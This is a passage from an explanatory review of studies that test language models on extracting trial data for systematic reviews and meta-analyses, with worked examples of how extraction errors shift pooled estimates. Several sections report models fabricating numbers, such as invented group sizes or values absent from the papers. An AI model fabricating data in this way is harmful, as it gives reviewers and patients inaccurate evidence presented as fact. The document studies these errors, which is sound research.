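In *Evaluating the OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo's performance in extracting information from scientific articles*, Gue, Abdul Rahim and colleagues (2024) picked 20 papers at random from PubMed, all on diabetic retinopathy (retinal damage caused by diabetes). One researcher extracted four items from each paper, a second checked them, and a third helped settle disagreements. GPT-3.5 Turbo then answered the same questions using a batch of PDF files. It could not process three of the papers, which were not in PDF format.

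The letter doesn't make clear how much of the other 17 papers the model received. A diagram labels the set-up "retrieval-augmented generation", meaning that the model received only passages selected by a search step. But the letter also recommends this technique for future work, and it doesn't state how many passages the model received. If the search step missed the paragraph on exclusion criteria, the model could not have reported them.

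The model matched the human data on the country of the study in all 17 papers, on significant risk factors in 11 (64.7%), on inclusion and exclusion criteria in 8 (47.1%), and on odds ratios with their 95% confidence intervals in 7 (41.2%). (An odds ratio compares the odds of a disease in people with and without a factor such as high blood pressure.) Gue and colleagues note that complete odds ratios often appeared only in images, which the model could not read. They also found that it did worse when one prompt asked for two kinds of information, as both low-scoring prompts did.

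Only a complete match counted as correct, so an answer that left out one exclusion criterion was scored the same as one that invented the whole list. The letter therefore gives no hallucination rate. Fabrication could explain all, some or none of the unmatched odds ratios in the ten papers.

The model took 5 minutes and the researcher took 1,310 minutes, or almost 22 hours. These times don't include checking the model's answers, which the letter recommends. The model's odds ratios were wrong or incomplete in more than half of the papers, so checking would have meant redoing much of the work.

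The letter does not state the study designs, but the risk factors and odds ratios suggest that most were observational, meaning that the researchers assigned no treatments. If so, the test is a poor guide to performance on trial reports. It did not cover arms, doses or numbers randomised, and a table of odds ratios for many risk factors is laid out differently from a trial's main result. The findings on country and eligibility criteria probably apply best to trial reports.

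### GPT-4 at the 2023 Evidence Synthesis Hackathon

Schmidt, Hair and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Use of a Large Language Model for Data Extraction*, tested GPT-4 during a three-day event in Newcastle. They chose 12 studies in each of three domains: human clinical trials, animal experiments, and social science evaluations. In each domain, they used two studies to write the prompts and ten to test them, and did not look at the test studies until the prompts were finished. This separation, which the cancer study lacked, makes the scores more believable. The human-extracted data were less solid because only one person extracted each study, with no independent second extraction.

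Software for managing reviews sent each abstract to GPT-4 in a single request, with all the questions and an instruction to return "false" for anything the text did not contain. Two reviewers then rated each answer as complete, partial or incorrect, and counted a correct "false" as complete.

Of 250 answers, 194 (78%) were complete, 32 partial and 24 incorrect. (The paper reports 260 answers, but its counts add up to 250.) The share of complete answers was 82% for clinical trials, 80% for animal studies and 72% for social science. Two of the seven questions about each trial were whether it involved humans and whether it involved animals, and GPT-4, as expected, got both right every time. Without them, the share for trials falls to 38 of 50, or 76%.

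Only one of the 70 answers on the trials was incorrect, a list of outcomes, and 11 were partial. Social science accounted for 21 of the 24 incorrect answers overall. The incorrect category includes both missed and wrong values, and the published ratings do not separate them, so this study doesn't give a fabrication rate either.

The team uses the word "hallucinated" for only one answer, in which GPT-4 described an animal study as a randomised controlled trial although the abstract did not mention random allocation. This error could not have occurred in the clinical set, because all ten abstracts were about randomised trials. GPT-4 got the design completely right for nine of them and partly right for the last, a protocol for a pilot trial, but answering "randomised controlled trial" every time would have worked about as well.

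GPT-4 also produced what the team calls nonsensical results when asked to describe the intervention in a paper that had none. GPT-3.5 Turbo similarly invented control groups for single-group cancer studies, but here the model had explicit permission to answer "false", so permission to abstain evidently does not always prevent this kind of error.

### Copied and assembled fields

Some characteristics, such as the country or the total number of participants, can be copied because the answer is short and usually appears in one place. Others, such as the arms of a trial and the treatment each received, have to be assembled from several related pieces. A few need interpretation, such as naming a study design that the abstract only describes. The classification in the second column below is approximate, since a paper may state its design outright or give several totals. The scores count only complete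 answers.

| Field | What it requires | GPT-3.5 Turbo, retinopathy papers | GPT-4, all abstracts | GPT-4, trial abstracts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | Copying | 17 of 17 | 9 of 10 | Not asked |
| Number of participants | Copying | Not asked | 27 of 30 | 9 of 10 |
| Description of participants | Assembly | Not asked | 23 of 30 | 7 of 10 |
| Groups or treatments compared | Assembly | Not asked | 23 of 30 | 8 of 10 |
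| Outcomes measured | Assembly | Not asked | 20 of 30 | 5 of 10 |
| Significant risk factors | Assembly | 11 of 17 | Not asked | Not asked |
| Eligibility criteria | Assembly | 8 of 17 | Not asked | Not asked |
| Odds ratios with intervals | Assembly | 7 of 17 | Not asked | Not asked |
| Study design | Interpretation | Not asked | 14 of 30 | 9 of 10 |
| Method of causal inference | Interpretation | Not asked | 6 of 10 | Not asked |

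Country is the only field that both tests included, so the table can't show which model was better. Within each test, the model was more accurate on fields it could copy from the paper. GPT-4's one error on country is consistent with this, because that study covered farms across Central and Eastern Europe and there was no single country to copy. When the hackathon team ran the same prompts again, yes-or-no answers and numbers never changed, but 46 of 150 text answers did, including 11 that changed in meaning.

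The scoring rule alone could produce much of the gap, so I would not conclude that the models were bad at assembly itself.

If a model gets each of a paper's eight eligibility criteria right 91% of the time, independently, it will produce a complete list only 0.91⁸, or 47%, of the time. GPT-3.5 Turbo also scored 47%. The hackathon ratings are consistent with this. On participants, comparisons and outcomes, GPT-4 gave 20 partial answers and only 4 incorrect ones, so it mostly had some of the right details. On study design and causal inference, it gave 12 incorrect answers and 8 partial ones. It seems to have been plainly wrong more often when it had to interpret a paper than when it had to assemble details from it.

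*Diagnosing Structural Failures in LLM-Based Evidence Extraction for Meta-Analysis* offers a more controlled comparison, because it kept the papers and models the same and varied how many facts had to be combined. The papers reported statistical associations in five research fields and were not chosen as trials. Average F1 was 0.72 for country, 0.70 for sample size and 0.35 for the study population. Tasks that combined the population with country, sample size or both averaged 0.24. Accumulated errors could explain most of that drop, since 0.35 times 0.70 is about 0.25, but this calculation is rough because F1 is not a probability. The population score is also a reason for caution about the classification, since a single item on the form can still be hard to extract.

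Newer models are still more accurate on some fields than others. In *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews using GPT-5.2 and Google Gemini Pro* (Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro both got all 32 basic study details right but only 44 of 64 details of repeat surgery.

### How the text reached the model

Problems with reading PDFs may explain as much of the early results as the fields being extracted do. *Performance of two large language models for data extraction in evidence synthesis* (2024) tested GPT-4 on ten full articles, using a third-party plug-in to read the PDFs. Accuracy was 68.8%, and most of the errors came from the plug-in. When the researchers supplied selected text from the same articles, GPT-4 got every item right. That score overstates what the model could do alone, because selecting the text is part of extraction. Still, the gain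 was so large that it is risky to blame GPT-3.5 Turbo itself for its low scores on the retinopathy papers.

Anthropic's Claude 2, from the same period, could take a whole PDF without a plug-in. Gartlehner, Kahwati and colleagues (2023), in *Data Extraction for Evidence Synthesis Using a Large Language Model*, gave it ten reports of psoriasis drug trials. It extracted the inclusion criteria correctly from all ten and the exclusion criteria from nine, far better than the 8 of 17 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Three of the ten reports were also used to develop the prompts, which may have improved its results. The study counted fabricated data separately and found that Claude 2 correctly reported every missing item as missing, but only three of the 160 items were missing, so it had little opportunity to fabricate.

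Liu, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *AI-driven evidence synthesis*, also used Claude 2 on ten trials and found perfect scores for inclusion and exclusion criteria. The model got the number randomised right in all 22 entries, but the number assessed for eligibility in only 4 and the number excluded before randomisation in only 2. The entries appear to be one per arm, which doesn't suit the last two counts because they include people not yet assigned to an arm. Liu and colleagues attribute 38% of all errors to stated values that the model overlooked and 62% to values that it failed to infer from other information, so working out an unstated number was apparently harder for it than gathering a long list.

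The closest figure to an early fabrication rate for GPT-4 on full documents comes from a review outside clinical trials. Khraisha, Put and colleagues (2023), in *Can large language models replace humans in the systematic review process?*, pasted the methods and results sections of 30 documents on refugee parenting into ChatGPT in pieces. Where the human reviewer had recorded no data, GPT-4 disagreed in 6% to 16% of cases, depending on the type of document. Presumably GPT-4 supplied a value in these cases, but some of the values may have been real ones that the reviewer missed, because only one person had extracted the data.

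### The uncertainty in so few papers

A score of 17 out of 17 looks decisive, but it is compatible with a fairly high error rate. If the model's true accuracy on such papers is *p*, the chance of 17 correct answers in a row is *p*¹⁷. The lower end of the exact 95% confidence interval is the value of *p* at which that chance is 2.5%:

*p* = 0.025^(1/17) ≈ 0.805

The interval therefore runs from about 80% to 100%, so the model could have got the country wrong in nearly one paper in five. The same method gives 18% to 67% for the odds ratios and 38% to 86% for the risk factors. The data support the claim that country was easier to extract than odds ratios, but not that risk factors were easier than odds ratios.

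With ten papers the intervals are wider still. GPT-4's score of 5 out of 10 on trial outcomes has an interval of 19% to 81%, and its 9 out of 10 on trial design has one of 55.5% to 99.75%. These intervals account for chance in which papers were tested, but not for mistakes in the human data or a different choice of prompt. The hackathon's percentages have nevertheless been applied more generally. *Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research*, a 2026 review, gives the accuracy of single-model extraction as about 80% overall, 82% for clinical studies and 72% for social science. Those figures match the hackathon's, in which the clinical result came from ten abstracts and a 2023 model.

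## Numerical results from randomised trials

Because a trial's results go straight into the pooled estimate, errors in them matter more than a wrong country or a missing exclusion criterion, which seldom changes a review's conclusion. For a binary outcome such as death, a meta-analysis needs four numbers from each two-arm trial: the number of events and the group size in each arm. For a continuous outcome such as a pain score, it needs six: the mean, standard deviation and group size in each arm.

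Models also extract results less accurately than background details. In *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction* (2026), ChatGPT-4o filled in 81.6% of background items but only 64.4% of outcome items without error across 36 studies.

### The numbers behind 699 comparisons

Yun, Pogrebitskiy and colleagues (2024) ran the most detailed early test, reported in *Automatically Extracting Numerical Results from Randomized Controlled Trials with Large Language Models*. They randomly sampled 120 trial reports from an existing collection, in which medical experts had recorded whether a treatment raised, lowered or did not change an outcome, and added the underlying numbers. Each of the 699 resulting records names an intervention, a comparator and an outcome, and the model must find the numbers for exactly that combination. They used ten reports to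 write the prompts and the other 110, with 656 records, as the test set. About three quarters of the outcomes were continuous.

The models received only the abstract and the results section, and the annotators left a number blank if it wasn't in that text. This avoids the main flaw of the cancer study, in which the curators read the full papers but the models did not. Two team members with computer science backgrounds annotated every record independently, then agreed on a final version, with advice from a clinical researcher on difficult cases. If the question named no time point, they used the trial's primary time point, or the last one if there was no primary. They calculated standard deviations from 95% confidence intervals when necessary, but left the mean blank if a report gave only a median. Only 59% of the records had enough numbers to calculate an effect.

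The test was zero-shot. In one step, the model judged whether the outcome was binary or continuous from its description alone. In a separate step, it returned the numbers, with "x" for any it could not find. Statistical software did the remaining arithmetic because the team didn't trust the models with it. For an exact match, all four entries for a binary outcome, or all six for a continuous one, had to agree with the reference. An "x" counted as a match if the reference entry was blank.

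### Scores by model

The paper's abstract mentions seven models, but the results cover eight. The last column below gives the share of calculable binary outcomes for which the model supplied enough numbers, correct or not, to calculate an effect.

| Model | Binary, all four right | Continuous, all six right | Binary, enough numbers supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 65.5% | 48.7% | 87.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 29.8% | 28.0% | 61.7% |
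| Mistral 7B Instruct | 16.4% | 9.5% | 87.2% |
| Gemma 7B Instruct | 13.5% | 8.7% | 58.9% |
| Alpaca 13B | 3.5% | 3.9% | 9.2% |
| PMC LLaMA | 3.5% | 3.9% | 7.1% |
| BioMistral | 3.5% | 4.1% | 0% |
| OLMo 7B Instruct | 1.2% | 3.5% | 24.1% |

Mistral's results are the most worrying for a reviewer. It supplied a usable set of numbers almost as often as GPT-4, so its table would have looked about as complete, but it got all four numbers right only a quarter as often.

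BioMistral's scores show how much credit a model could get from blanks in the reference. The reported decimals are consistent with 171 binary-outcome records, which contain 684 numbers. The reference is blank for 72 of these, and the paper lists 612 cases in which BioMistral gave "unknown" for an available number, which accounts for all the rest. Some of these may have been unreadable answers, which the scoring treated as unknown. BioMistral still got 3.5% of the records right because the reference for those was entirely blank. A program that printed only "x" would therefore have matched or beaten Alpaca, PMC LLaMA and OLMo on both kinds of outcome.

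The blanks also affect the scores for single numbers. For the treatment group's standard deviation, GPT-4 was scored correct in 75.1% of continuous records and BioMistral in 47.0%, although BioMistral never gave a value.

Pronesti, Lorandi and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Study-Level Inference from Clinical Trial Papers via Reinforcement Learning-Based Numeric Reasoning*, retested GPT-4 on only the 413 records with complete data. It got every number right in 34.5% of them, compared with about 53% of all records in the original test set. The prompts also differed, so excluding incomplete records may not explain the whole drop. A 7-billion-parameter model that the team had trained for this task did best in the retest, at 41.2%.

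Another early test found an even wider gap in accuracy between counts and means. In *How good are large language models for automated data extraction*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested two AI tools, ChatPDF and Claude, on randomised trials from two systematic reviews. The first set had 39 trials and ten binary outcomes. ChatPDF got 40% to 87% of the treatment group's event counts right, depending on the outcome, and Claude got 46% to 97%. The second set had 49 trials and one continuous outcome, and the team tested only Claude on it. Claude's accuracy ranged from 33% to 39% across six extraction tasks.

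Sun and colleagues conclude that for binary outcomes the tools can do as well as people or better, but their comparison doesn't support this. The human error rate they cite, up to 67%, is measured per meta-analysis, which is a different unit from the one used for the tools. A meta-analysis of ten trials uses 40 numbers for one binary outcome. If people got 2.7% of those numbers wrong, independently, about 67% of such meta-analyses would contain at least one error.

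They also ran each task three times. Agreement between runs was generally good, with kappas of 0.78 to 0.96 for ChatPDF and 0.65 to 0.82 for Claude. Given how often the answers were wrong, the tools must have repeated many of their mistakes, so a reviewer who relied on a second run to catch errors would have missed the repeated ones.

### Fabricated numbers, misplaced numbers and failed inferences

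Yun and colleagues compared each entry from GPT-4 and Mistral with the reference and sorted the errors by type. One record can contain several types of error, so the counts overlap.

| Error | GPT-4, binary | GPT-4, continuous | Mistral, binary | Mistral, continuous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong number | 34 | 113 | 123 | 226 |
| "Unknown" for an available number | 20 | 142 | 7 | 171 |
| A number where the reference is blank | 12 | 38 | 25 | 171 |

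The last row may include misstatements as well as fabrications, because the annotators left the mean blank when a report gave a median, and a model that entered the median there would be counted in this row. The first row is just as mixed, because a wrong number may be invented or copied from the next column of the report's table. The team examined a sample of 136 GPT-4 errors to find the reasons. They didn't report a count for each reason, but they gave examples of three quite different problems.

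Some numbers were fabricated, in that they appeared nowhere in the trial report.

Other errors were real numbers taken from the wrong arm, outcome or time point. When a report gave measurements before and after treatment, the models sometimes extracted only the earlier ones, which cannot show whether the treatment worked. They also occasionally confused standard errors with standard deviations, a mistake people have long made too, and one that can give a trial a hundred times its proper weight. The closest figure to a rate for misplaced numbers comes from *Diagnosing Structural Failures in LLM-Based Evidence Extraction for Meta-Analysis*, which tested two newer models on studies of statistical associations. In 21.6% of the wrong records on its two most demanding tasks, the model had found a genuine pair of variables but attached it to the wrong method, effect or condition. The share may be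 lower for trials, which usually have fewer analyses per paper.

In the third group, the model failed to work out a number that the report implied. One abstract described 40 patients randomised to chemotherapy with or without amifostine, and reported severe mouth inflammation in 25% of those without the drug and 0% of those with it. The reference has 5 events among 20 patients without the drug and 0 among 20 with it. GPT-4 entered the percentage as a count, giving 25 events for the group without the drug, and entered "unknown" for both group sizes.

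The 25 is wrong, but the two unknowns are debatable. Yun and colleagues argue that most people would assume 20 patients per group without other information. GPT-3.5 Turbo made up the same even split on the cancer trial abstracts, but here the even split is the reference answer and abstaining counts as an error. At least some of GPT-4's "unknown" errors are therefore answers that a careful reviewer would prefer, because the reviewer can still enter 20 and mark it as an assumption. That is much harder to do if the model has already entered 20 as a fact.

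The models also often returned "unknown" for negative values, possibly because the text had two hyphens before the number instead of a minus sign.

### What one wrong arm size does to a pooled result

An invented trial shows what an even split can do. An abstract reports that 150 people took part, and that 20 people on the drug and 15 on placebo had a heart attack. In fact the trial randomised two people to the drug for each one to placebo, so the groups had 100 and 50 people. The risk ratio, which is the risk with the drug divided by the risk with placebo, is

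(20/100) / (15/50) = 0.20 / 0.30 = 0.67

and the drug seems to prevent about a third of heart attacks. A model that assumes 75 people per group produces

(20/75) / (15/75) = 20/15 = 1.33

and the drug now seems to cause them. Both event counts are right, so the group sizes alone cause the reversal. When the denominators are equal they cancel out, so an even split always multiplies the risk ratio by the true allocation ratio, which here is 2.

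How far this moves a meta-analysis depends on the trial's weight. Risk ratios are pooled on the log scale, where each trial's weight is 1 divided by the variance. With *a* events among *n₁* people in one group and *c* among *n₂* in the other, Pronesti and colleagues use the standard formula

variance = 1/*a* − 1/*n₁* + 1/*c* − 1/*n₂*

This gives 0.087 with the right group sizes and 0.090 with the wrong ones, so the weights are 11.5 and 11.1. The false result therefore gets almost the same weight as the true one. If the trial has a share *s* of the total weight, the error multiplies the pooled risk ratio by roughly 2 to the power *s*. The table assumes that the other trials together give a risk ratio of 0.80 and that all trials estimate the same underlying effect.

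| Trial's share of the weight | Pooled risk ratio, right group sizes (95% interval) | Pooled risk ratio, 75 per group (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.80 (0.73 to 0.86) | 0.81 (0.74 to 0.88) |
| 10% | 0.79 (0.65 to 0.94) | 0.84 (0.70 to 1.01) |
| 50% | 0.73 (0.49 to 1.10) | 1.03 (0.68 to 1.55) |

At 2%, nobody would notice. At 10%, the estimate moves a little, but the interval includes 1, so the reviewers could no longer report a clear benefit. At 50%, the apparent benefit disappears. A random-effects analysis, which allows the true effect to vary between trials, weights trials more evenly, so a wrong entry in a small trial can distort the result more.

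The weighting of trials also helps to explain the most encouraging result in Yun and colleagues' paper. They repeated a Cochrane meta-analysis of deaths within 28 days among COVID-19 patients treated with remdesivir, using numbers that GPT-4 and Mistral had each extracted from the four trials. With either model's numbers, the pooled odds ratio was 0.92 (95% interval 0.80 to 1.07), which matched Cochrane's estimate, and the interval was off by only 0.1. But both models made mistakes on one of the trials. GPT-4 gave 5 deaths among 396 patients on remdesivir, and Yun and colleagues describe both numbers as hallucinated. Mistral gave 2 deaths among 197, which they attribute to the wrong time point.

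Neither mistake mattered much, because the trial had only about 1% of the weight. The World Health Organization's trial had 78%, so an error that doubled its odds ratio would have raised the pooled figure from 0.92 to about 1.6. Both models did make errors on that trial, where the correct numbers had to be calculated, but the paper describes the errors' effect on the pooled result as very minor.

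Errors often matter more at the level of a single trial. In their retest, Pronesti and colleagues checked whether each wrong extraction changed the trial's conclusion, defined as whether its confidence interval favoured the treatment, favoured the control or was inconclusive. The conclusion changed for 44% of GPT-4's errors and 28% of the errors made by their own trained model.

### From papers to a pooled estimate

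By 2025, researchers were building extraction into larger systems that also select results and run the statistics. *Accelerating clinical evidence synthesis with large language models* (2025) reports that one of these systems, TrialMind, extracted trial results with 65% to 84% accuracy in four areas of cancer treatment, compared with 50% to 54% for GPT-4. *What level of automation is “good enough”?* (2025) found that customised prompts helped, particularly with statistical results.

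Small models have improved too. In *EviSearch* (Ahuja, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026), an open model with 27 billion parameters filled in a 133-column table from reports of prostate cancer trials and scored about 89% in a single pass. That average covers trial design and patient characteristics as well as results, and it includes partial credit and correct "not reported" entries, so accuracy on the results alone could be quite different.

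AutoForest takes a set of papers and produces a forest plot, a chart of each trial's effect and the pooled estimate. In *AUTOFOREST*, Pronesti, Miculescu and colleagues (2026) tested the system with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 32 plots from 18 Cochrane reviews. Four clinical experts and four graduate students made plots both by hand and with the system.

| Group | By hand | AutoForest alone | AutoForest, then human edits | Minutes per plot, by hand and with edits |
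|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 36.9% | 83.3% | 86.4% | 53.8 and 26.5 |
| Experts | 45.8% | 82.5% | 90.2% | 70.4 and 29.8 |

An accuracy of more than 80% without human help is far higher than GPT-4's in 2024. The scores for hand extraction are less convincing as a guide to normal practice. Experts got more than half of the numbers wrong, whereas extractors in earlier studies had error rates of around 15%. Scoring against the published plots may partly explain the difference, since a participant who chose a different but defensible result from the paper would lose the point. In one printed example, an expert got only three of eight numbers right after failing to find the data for one study and taking figures from the wrong results section.

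AutoForest's published prompt requires a number in every slot and has no option for a missing value. It also tells the model to use the latest time point if none is close to the one requested. This rule is reasonable, but a reader can't tell from the plot whether a figure belongs to the requested time point. The study does not report how many of the wrong numbers were fabricated. Pronesti and colleagues note that they have not yet tested trials with more than two arms, which contain more numbers that the model could extract by mistake.

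Agreement on the pooled estimate is a weak test of such systems. In *AutoSynthesis*, Taherinezhad, Maier and colleagues (2026) compared their system with a published non-medical meta-analysis on whether language models are more persuasive than people. The system's pooled effect was 0.143 standard deviations and the published one was 0.020. They describe this as close agreement because the gap is within 0.20, a margin taken from earlier work on reanalysis. That margin is larger than either estimate, and the system's 95% interval, 0.059 to 0.226, excludes the published value. Some of the gap arose because the system included different studies, but the pooled estimate alone doesn't show whether extraction errors also contributed.

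In *MetaRigor*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a more informative test in November 2026. From ten reviews, they listed 405 combinations of a trial and a result defined by comparison, population, outcome and time point. The trials had reported only 195 of these results, so a system lost precision if it supplied numbers for any of the others. A result counted as correct only if all of its four or six numbers matched. They tested their own system, two general-purpose agents (Codex CLI and OpenHands CLI) and two other meta-analysis systems, first with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and then with GPT-6.1 Terra.

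| System | Recall, DeepSeek | Precision, DeepSeek | Recall, GPT-6.1 Terra | Precision, GPT-6.1 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaRigor | 87.2% | 85.4% | 68.7% | 93.1% |
| Codex CLI | 84.6% | 84.6% | 61.5% | 95.2% |
| OpenHands CLI | 71.8% | 78.2% | 59.0% | 93.5% |
| meta-pipe | 40.5% | 76.7% | 29.2% | 98.3% |
| Manalyzer | 32.3% | 98.4% | 29.7% | 95.1% |

In MetaRigor, DeepSeek delivered 199 complete results, of which 29 were wrong. GPT-6.1 Terra delivered 144, of which only 10 were wrong, but it found 36 fewer correct results than DeepSeek. GPT-6.1 Terra's set is probably the better starting point for a reviewer who plans to fill the gaps by hand. Only 24 of the 195 reported results were continuous, so these scores mostly reflect event counts, which have always been easier for models to extract.

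Xie and colleagues also traced individual errors through to the final report. For one stroke trial, meta-pipe recorded 58 patients who died or needed constant care, when the reference count was 36, and the error carried over into the statistics and the manuscript. For another outcome, Codex CLI returned data for only one of six trials, too few to pool.

The hardest error to spot came from the SELECT2 trial, which compared surgical clot removal plus medical care with medical care alone. The review needed deaths within 90 days, which were 68 of 177 patients with clot removal and 71 of 171 without it. OpenHands CLI instead entered deaths in hospital, 42 of 178 and 44 of 174, under the 90-day heading. Both sets of figures give a risk ratio of about 0.93, so the trial's result looks right. But because fewer patients died in hospital, the variance formula above would give the trial only about half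 its proper weight. Looking up the four numbers in the article would not reveal the error, because they all appear there.

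## A 2025 benchmark in which models left out more than they invented

A trial result that a model fails to extract drops out of the pooled estimate, so omissions can distort a review as badly as wrong numbers. *What level of automation is “good enough”?*, an April 2025 paper by Lingbo Li, Anuradha Mathrani and Teo Susnjak of Massey University, measured both kinds of error. It tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, Grok-3 and GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap relative of GPT-4o, on full reports of randomised trials. The values the models supplied were mostly right, but the models missed many others, especially trial results. The scoring skipped most of the values that a model might have made up, so the study is much better evidence about omission than about fabrication.

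### The trials and the reference standard

The 58 trials came from six published meta-analyses, two in each of three clinical areas. The hypertension trials tested remote follow-up by pharmacists (13 trials) and a diet designed to lower blood pressure (10). The diabetes trials tested camel milk (10) and diets that raise blood sugar slowly (6). The orthopaedic trials looked at how a class of diabetes drugs affects bone (7) and compared metal plates with casts for broken wrists (12).

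Each model received the article as a PDF. The paper reports article lengths of 775 to 3,871 tokens, which is too short for most full trial reports. But every reported length is one more than a multiple of 258, the fixed number of tokens Gemini counts per PDF page, so the articles probably ran from 3 to 15 pages. The token counts don't show how much text the other two models received.

Li, Mathrani and Susnjak sorted the information into three types:

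- Statistical results covered sample sizes, treatments, outcome figures, side effects and dropouts.
- Quality assessment covered what the report stated about randomisation, allocation concealment and blinding.
- Study information covered the title, author, year, eligibility criteria and characteristics of the participants.

Study characteristics are therefore split between two of the types, with sample size under statistical results and participants' age under study information.

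The researchers built the reference standard by extracting data from the trial reports instead of copying the tables in the meta-analyses. They included only the outcomes that each meta-analysis had pooled. Two trained staff members checked the entries independently, and medical experts advised on the choice of variables.

### What the scoring counted

The researchers used Gemini to score the extractions, including its own, without telling it which model had produced them. For each value in the reference standard, Gemini labelled the model's answer correct, missing or hallucinated. A number within 1% of the reference counted as correct, and "not reported" counted as missing if the reference had a value. Two people scored a sample of 900 fields in the same way, and their labels matched Gemini's 96% of the time.

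The paper defines a hallucinated value as one that the trial report neither contains nor justifies. But Gemini did not have the report when it scored the answers, and it was instructed to ignore any field absent from the reference standard. If a report gave no mean age and a model entered 62, the reference would normally have no entry for age, so Gemini would not score the 62. Most of the errors labelled as hallucinations must therefore be misstatements of reported values. The quality fields may be an exception, because the scoring prompt treats "not reported" and "not mentioned" as equivalent, which suggests that some reference entries recorded a detail as missing.

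Some extra values would be real ones that the reference lacked, so counting them all as errors would not have solved the problem. *ClinicalTrialsHub* (2025) compared what GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro extracted from 100 trial papers with the same trials' entries in a public registry. For some fields, it attributes the discrepancies mainly to gaps in the registry, not to hallucination.

### High precision, low recall

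The table gives the results for the basic prompt, which was the same for every trial, and for the prompts customised to each meta-analysis.

| Information | Model | Precision, basic | Recall, basic | Precision, customised | Recall, customised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical results | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 91.1% | 44.5% | 95.2% | 76.0% |
| | Grok-3 | 93.9% | 38.9% | 92.1% | 69.7% |
| | GPT-4o-mini | 85.6% | 21.4% | 81.4% | 38.1% |
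| Quality assessment | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 91.4% | 70.2% | 92.0% | 72.7% |
| | Grok-3 | 93.6% | 76.0% | 95.3% | 78.2% |
| | GPT-4o-mini | 86.6% | 73.0% | 86.3% | 73.0% |
| Study information | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 87.0% | 63.1% | 84.5% | 80.8% |
| | Grok-3 | 91.3% | 75.4% | 88.7% | 84.1% |
| | GPT-4o-mini | 77.0% | 52.1% | 74.5% | 76.0% |

With the basic prompt, even the best model extracted fewer than half of the statistical results. Across all models and strategies, about 88% of the errors were missing values, and about three quarters of those were outcome measures. Another 10% of the errors were incorrect values. The rest were wrong units and answers that were too vague, such as "randomized" for a computer-generated list.

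Some of the omissions may come from the prompt, which prioritized the final follow-up even though the wrist-fracture analysis needed results at several time points. GPT-4o-mini found only about 16% of the statistical results in those trials.

Wrong values were more common among participant characteristics, where they made up a quarter of the errors. In one case, a model reported that the intervention group was 10% male, which was the figure for the whole trial. The correct figure was 5%. In another case, it reported 32 people in a control group of 17.

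Of the three models, GPT-4o-mini left out the most statistical results and had the lowest precision for every type of information. Li, Mathrani and Susnjak describe it as a cautious model that extracted less but made relatively few mistakes. Its low precision conflicts with the claim about mistakes and shows that a model can supply fewer values without being more accurate.

Oami, Okada and colleagues filled the gap on fabrication in *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction*, which tested 2024 models on 36 sepsis studies. Human reviewers classified each error, with these results for the first run of the basic prompt:

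| Model | Background items (504): missing | Incorrect | Fabricated | Outcome items (208): missing | Incorrect | Fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 46 | 21 | 2 | 62 | 11 | 2 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 15 | 17 | 1 | 26 | 1 | 2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 13 | 26 | 11 | 136 | 5 | 1 |

For outcomes, omissions far outnumbered all other errors. For background items, two of the three models gave incorrect values more often than they left values out, so the pattern is weaker for study characteristics. The highest fabrication rate was 11 of 504 items, or about 2%, though it would be higher as a share of only the items that the reports didn't contain.

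### Four prompting strategies

The **basic** method used one prompt to extract the design, participants, treatments and all reported outcomes. For each value, the model had to name the part of the paper it came from and rate its confidence as high, medium or low. It had to return "null" for a missing number and "not reported" for any other missing detail, and was not allowed to calculate anything.

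**Self-reflection.** The researchers gave each model its first answer and the PDF again, and asked it to list only the entries that were wrong, with a correction and evidence from the paper. They hoped this would also recover omitted values. On average, recall rose by 1.8 percentage points and precision by 0.1. But they had also told the models not to fill in missing values, which largely ruled out recovering them.

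Oami and colleagues used a more open instruction, asking the model to find problems in its answer and improve it. Gemini 1.5 Pro's share of error-free outcome items rose from 27.8% to 63.0%. In the first run, however, ChatGPT-4o's missing outcome items increased from 62 to 77 and Claude 3 Sonnet's from 26 to 41, so having a model review its answer does not reliably reduce omissions.

In the model ensemble, Gemini merged the three models' basic answers without access to the paper. If two models agreed, it kept their value. If all three differed, it chose the value with the highest confidence rating or, without ratings, the most complete and consistent one. Recall rose by an average of 5.9 points and precision by 2.0.

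Those averages include large gains over GPT-4o-mini, the weakest model. Across all 58 trials, the merged answers did not beat the best single model on precision or recall for any type of information. For statistical results, their recall was 43.0%, slightly below Gemini's 44.5% alone. The voting rule may partly explain this, since two models that missed a value could outvote the one that found it.

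For the **customised** prompt, the researchers adapted the basic prompt to each meta-analysis. The version for the bone trials told the model to act as an expert in bone disease and to keep the groups' baseline data separate. It named bone density at three sites and four markers of bone turnover as the outcomes to look for. The rest of the prompt stayed the same.

Recall rose by 14.8 points on average, while precision fell by 0.8. The paper's abstract describes this as a gain of "up to 15%", but 15 points is the average, not the maximum. Recall rose by an average of 26 points for statistical results, 17 for study information and less than 2 for quality assessment. Gemini's recall for statistical results rose by 31.5 points, while GPT-4o-mini's recall for quality assessment did not change.

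Part of this gain came from telling the models which outcomes the researchers would score. The reference standard contained only the pooled outcomes, and the basic prompt did not name them. Review teams can reasonably name the outcomes in their prompts, because they choose them in the protocol and any human extractor would have the list. The basic prompt's scores therefore understate what a review team should expect. With a form of 58 named items, Liu and colleagues got 94.8% correct answers from the older Claude 2 on ten trials.

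### How a review can be wrong without a wrong number

Suppose a review pools deaths from four trials of a drug. The trials have equal weight, and each needs four numbers.

| Trial | Where the report gives the deaths | True risk ratio | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Main text | 0.70 | All four numbers right |
| B | Main text | 0.70 | All four numbers right |
| C | A table only | 1.00 | Not reported |
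| D | A table only | 1.00 | Not reported |

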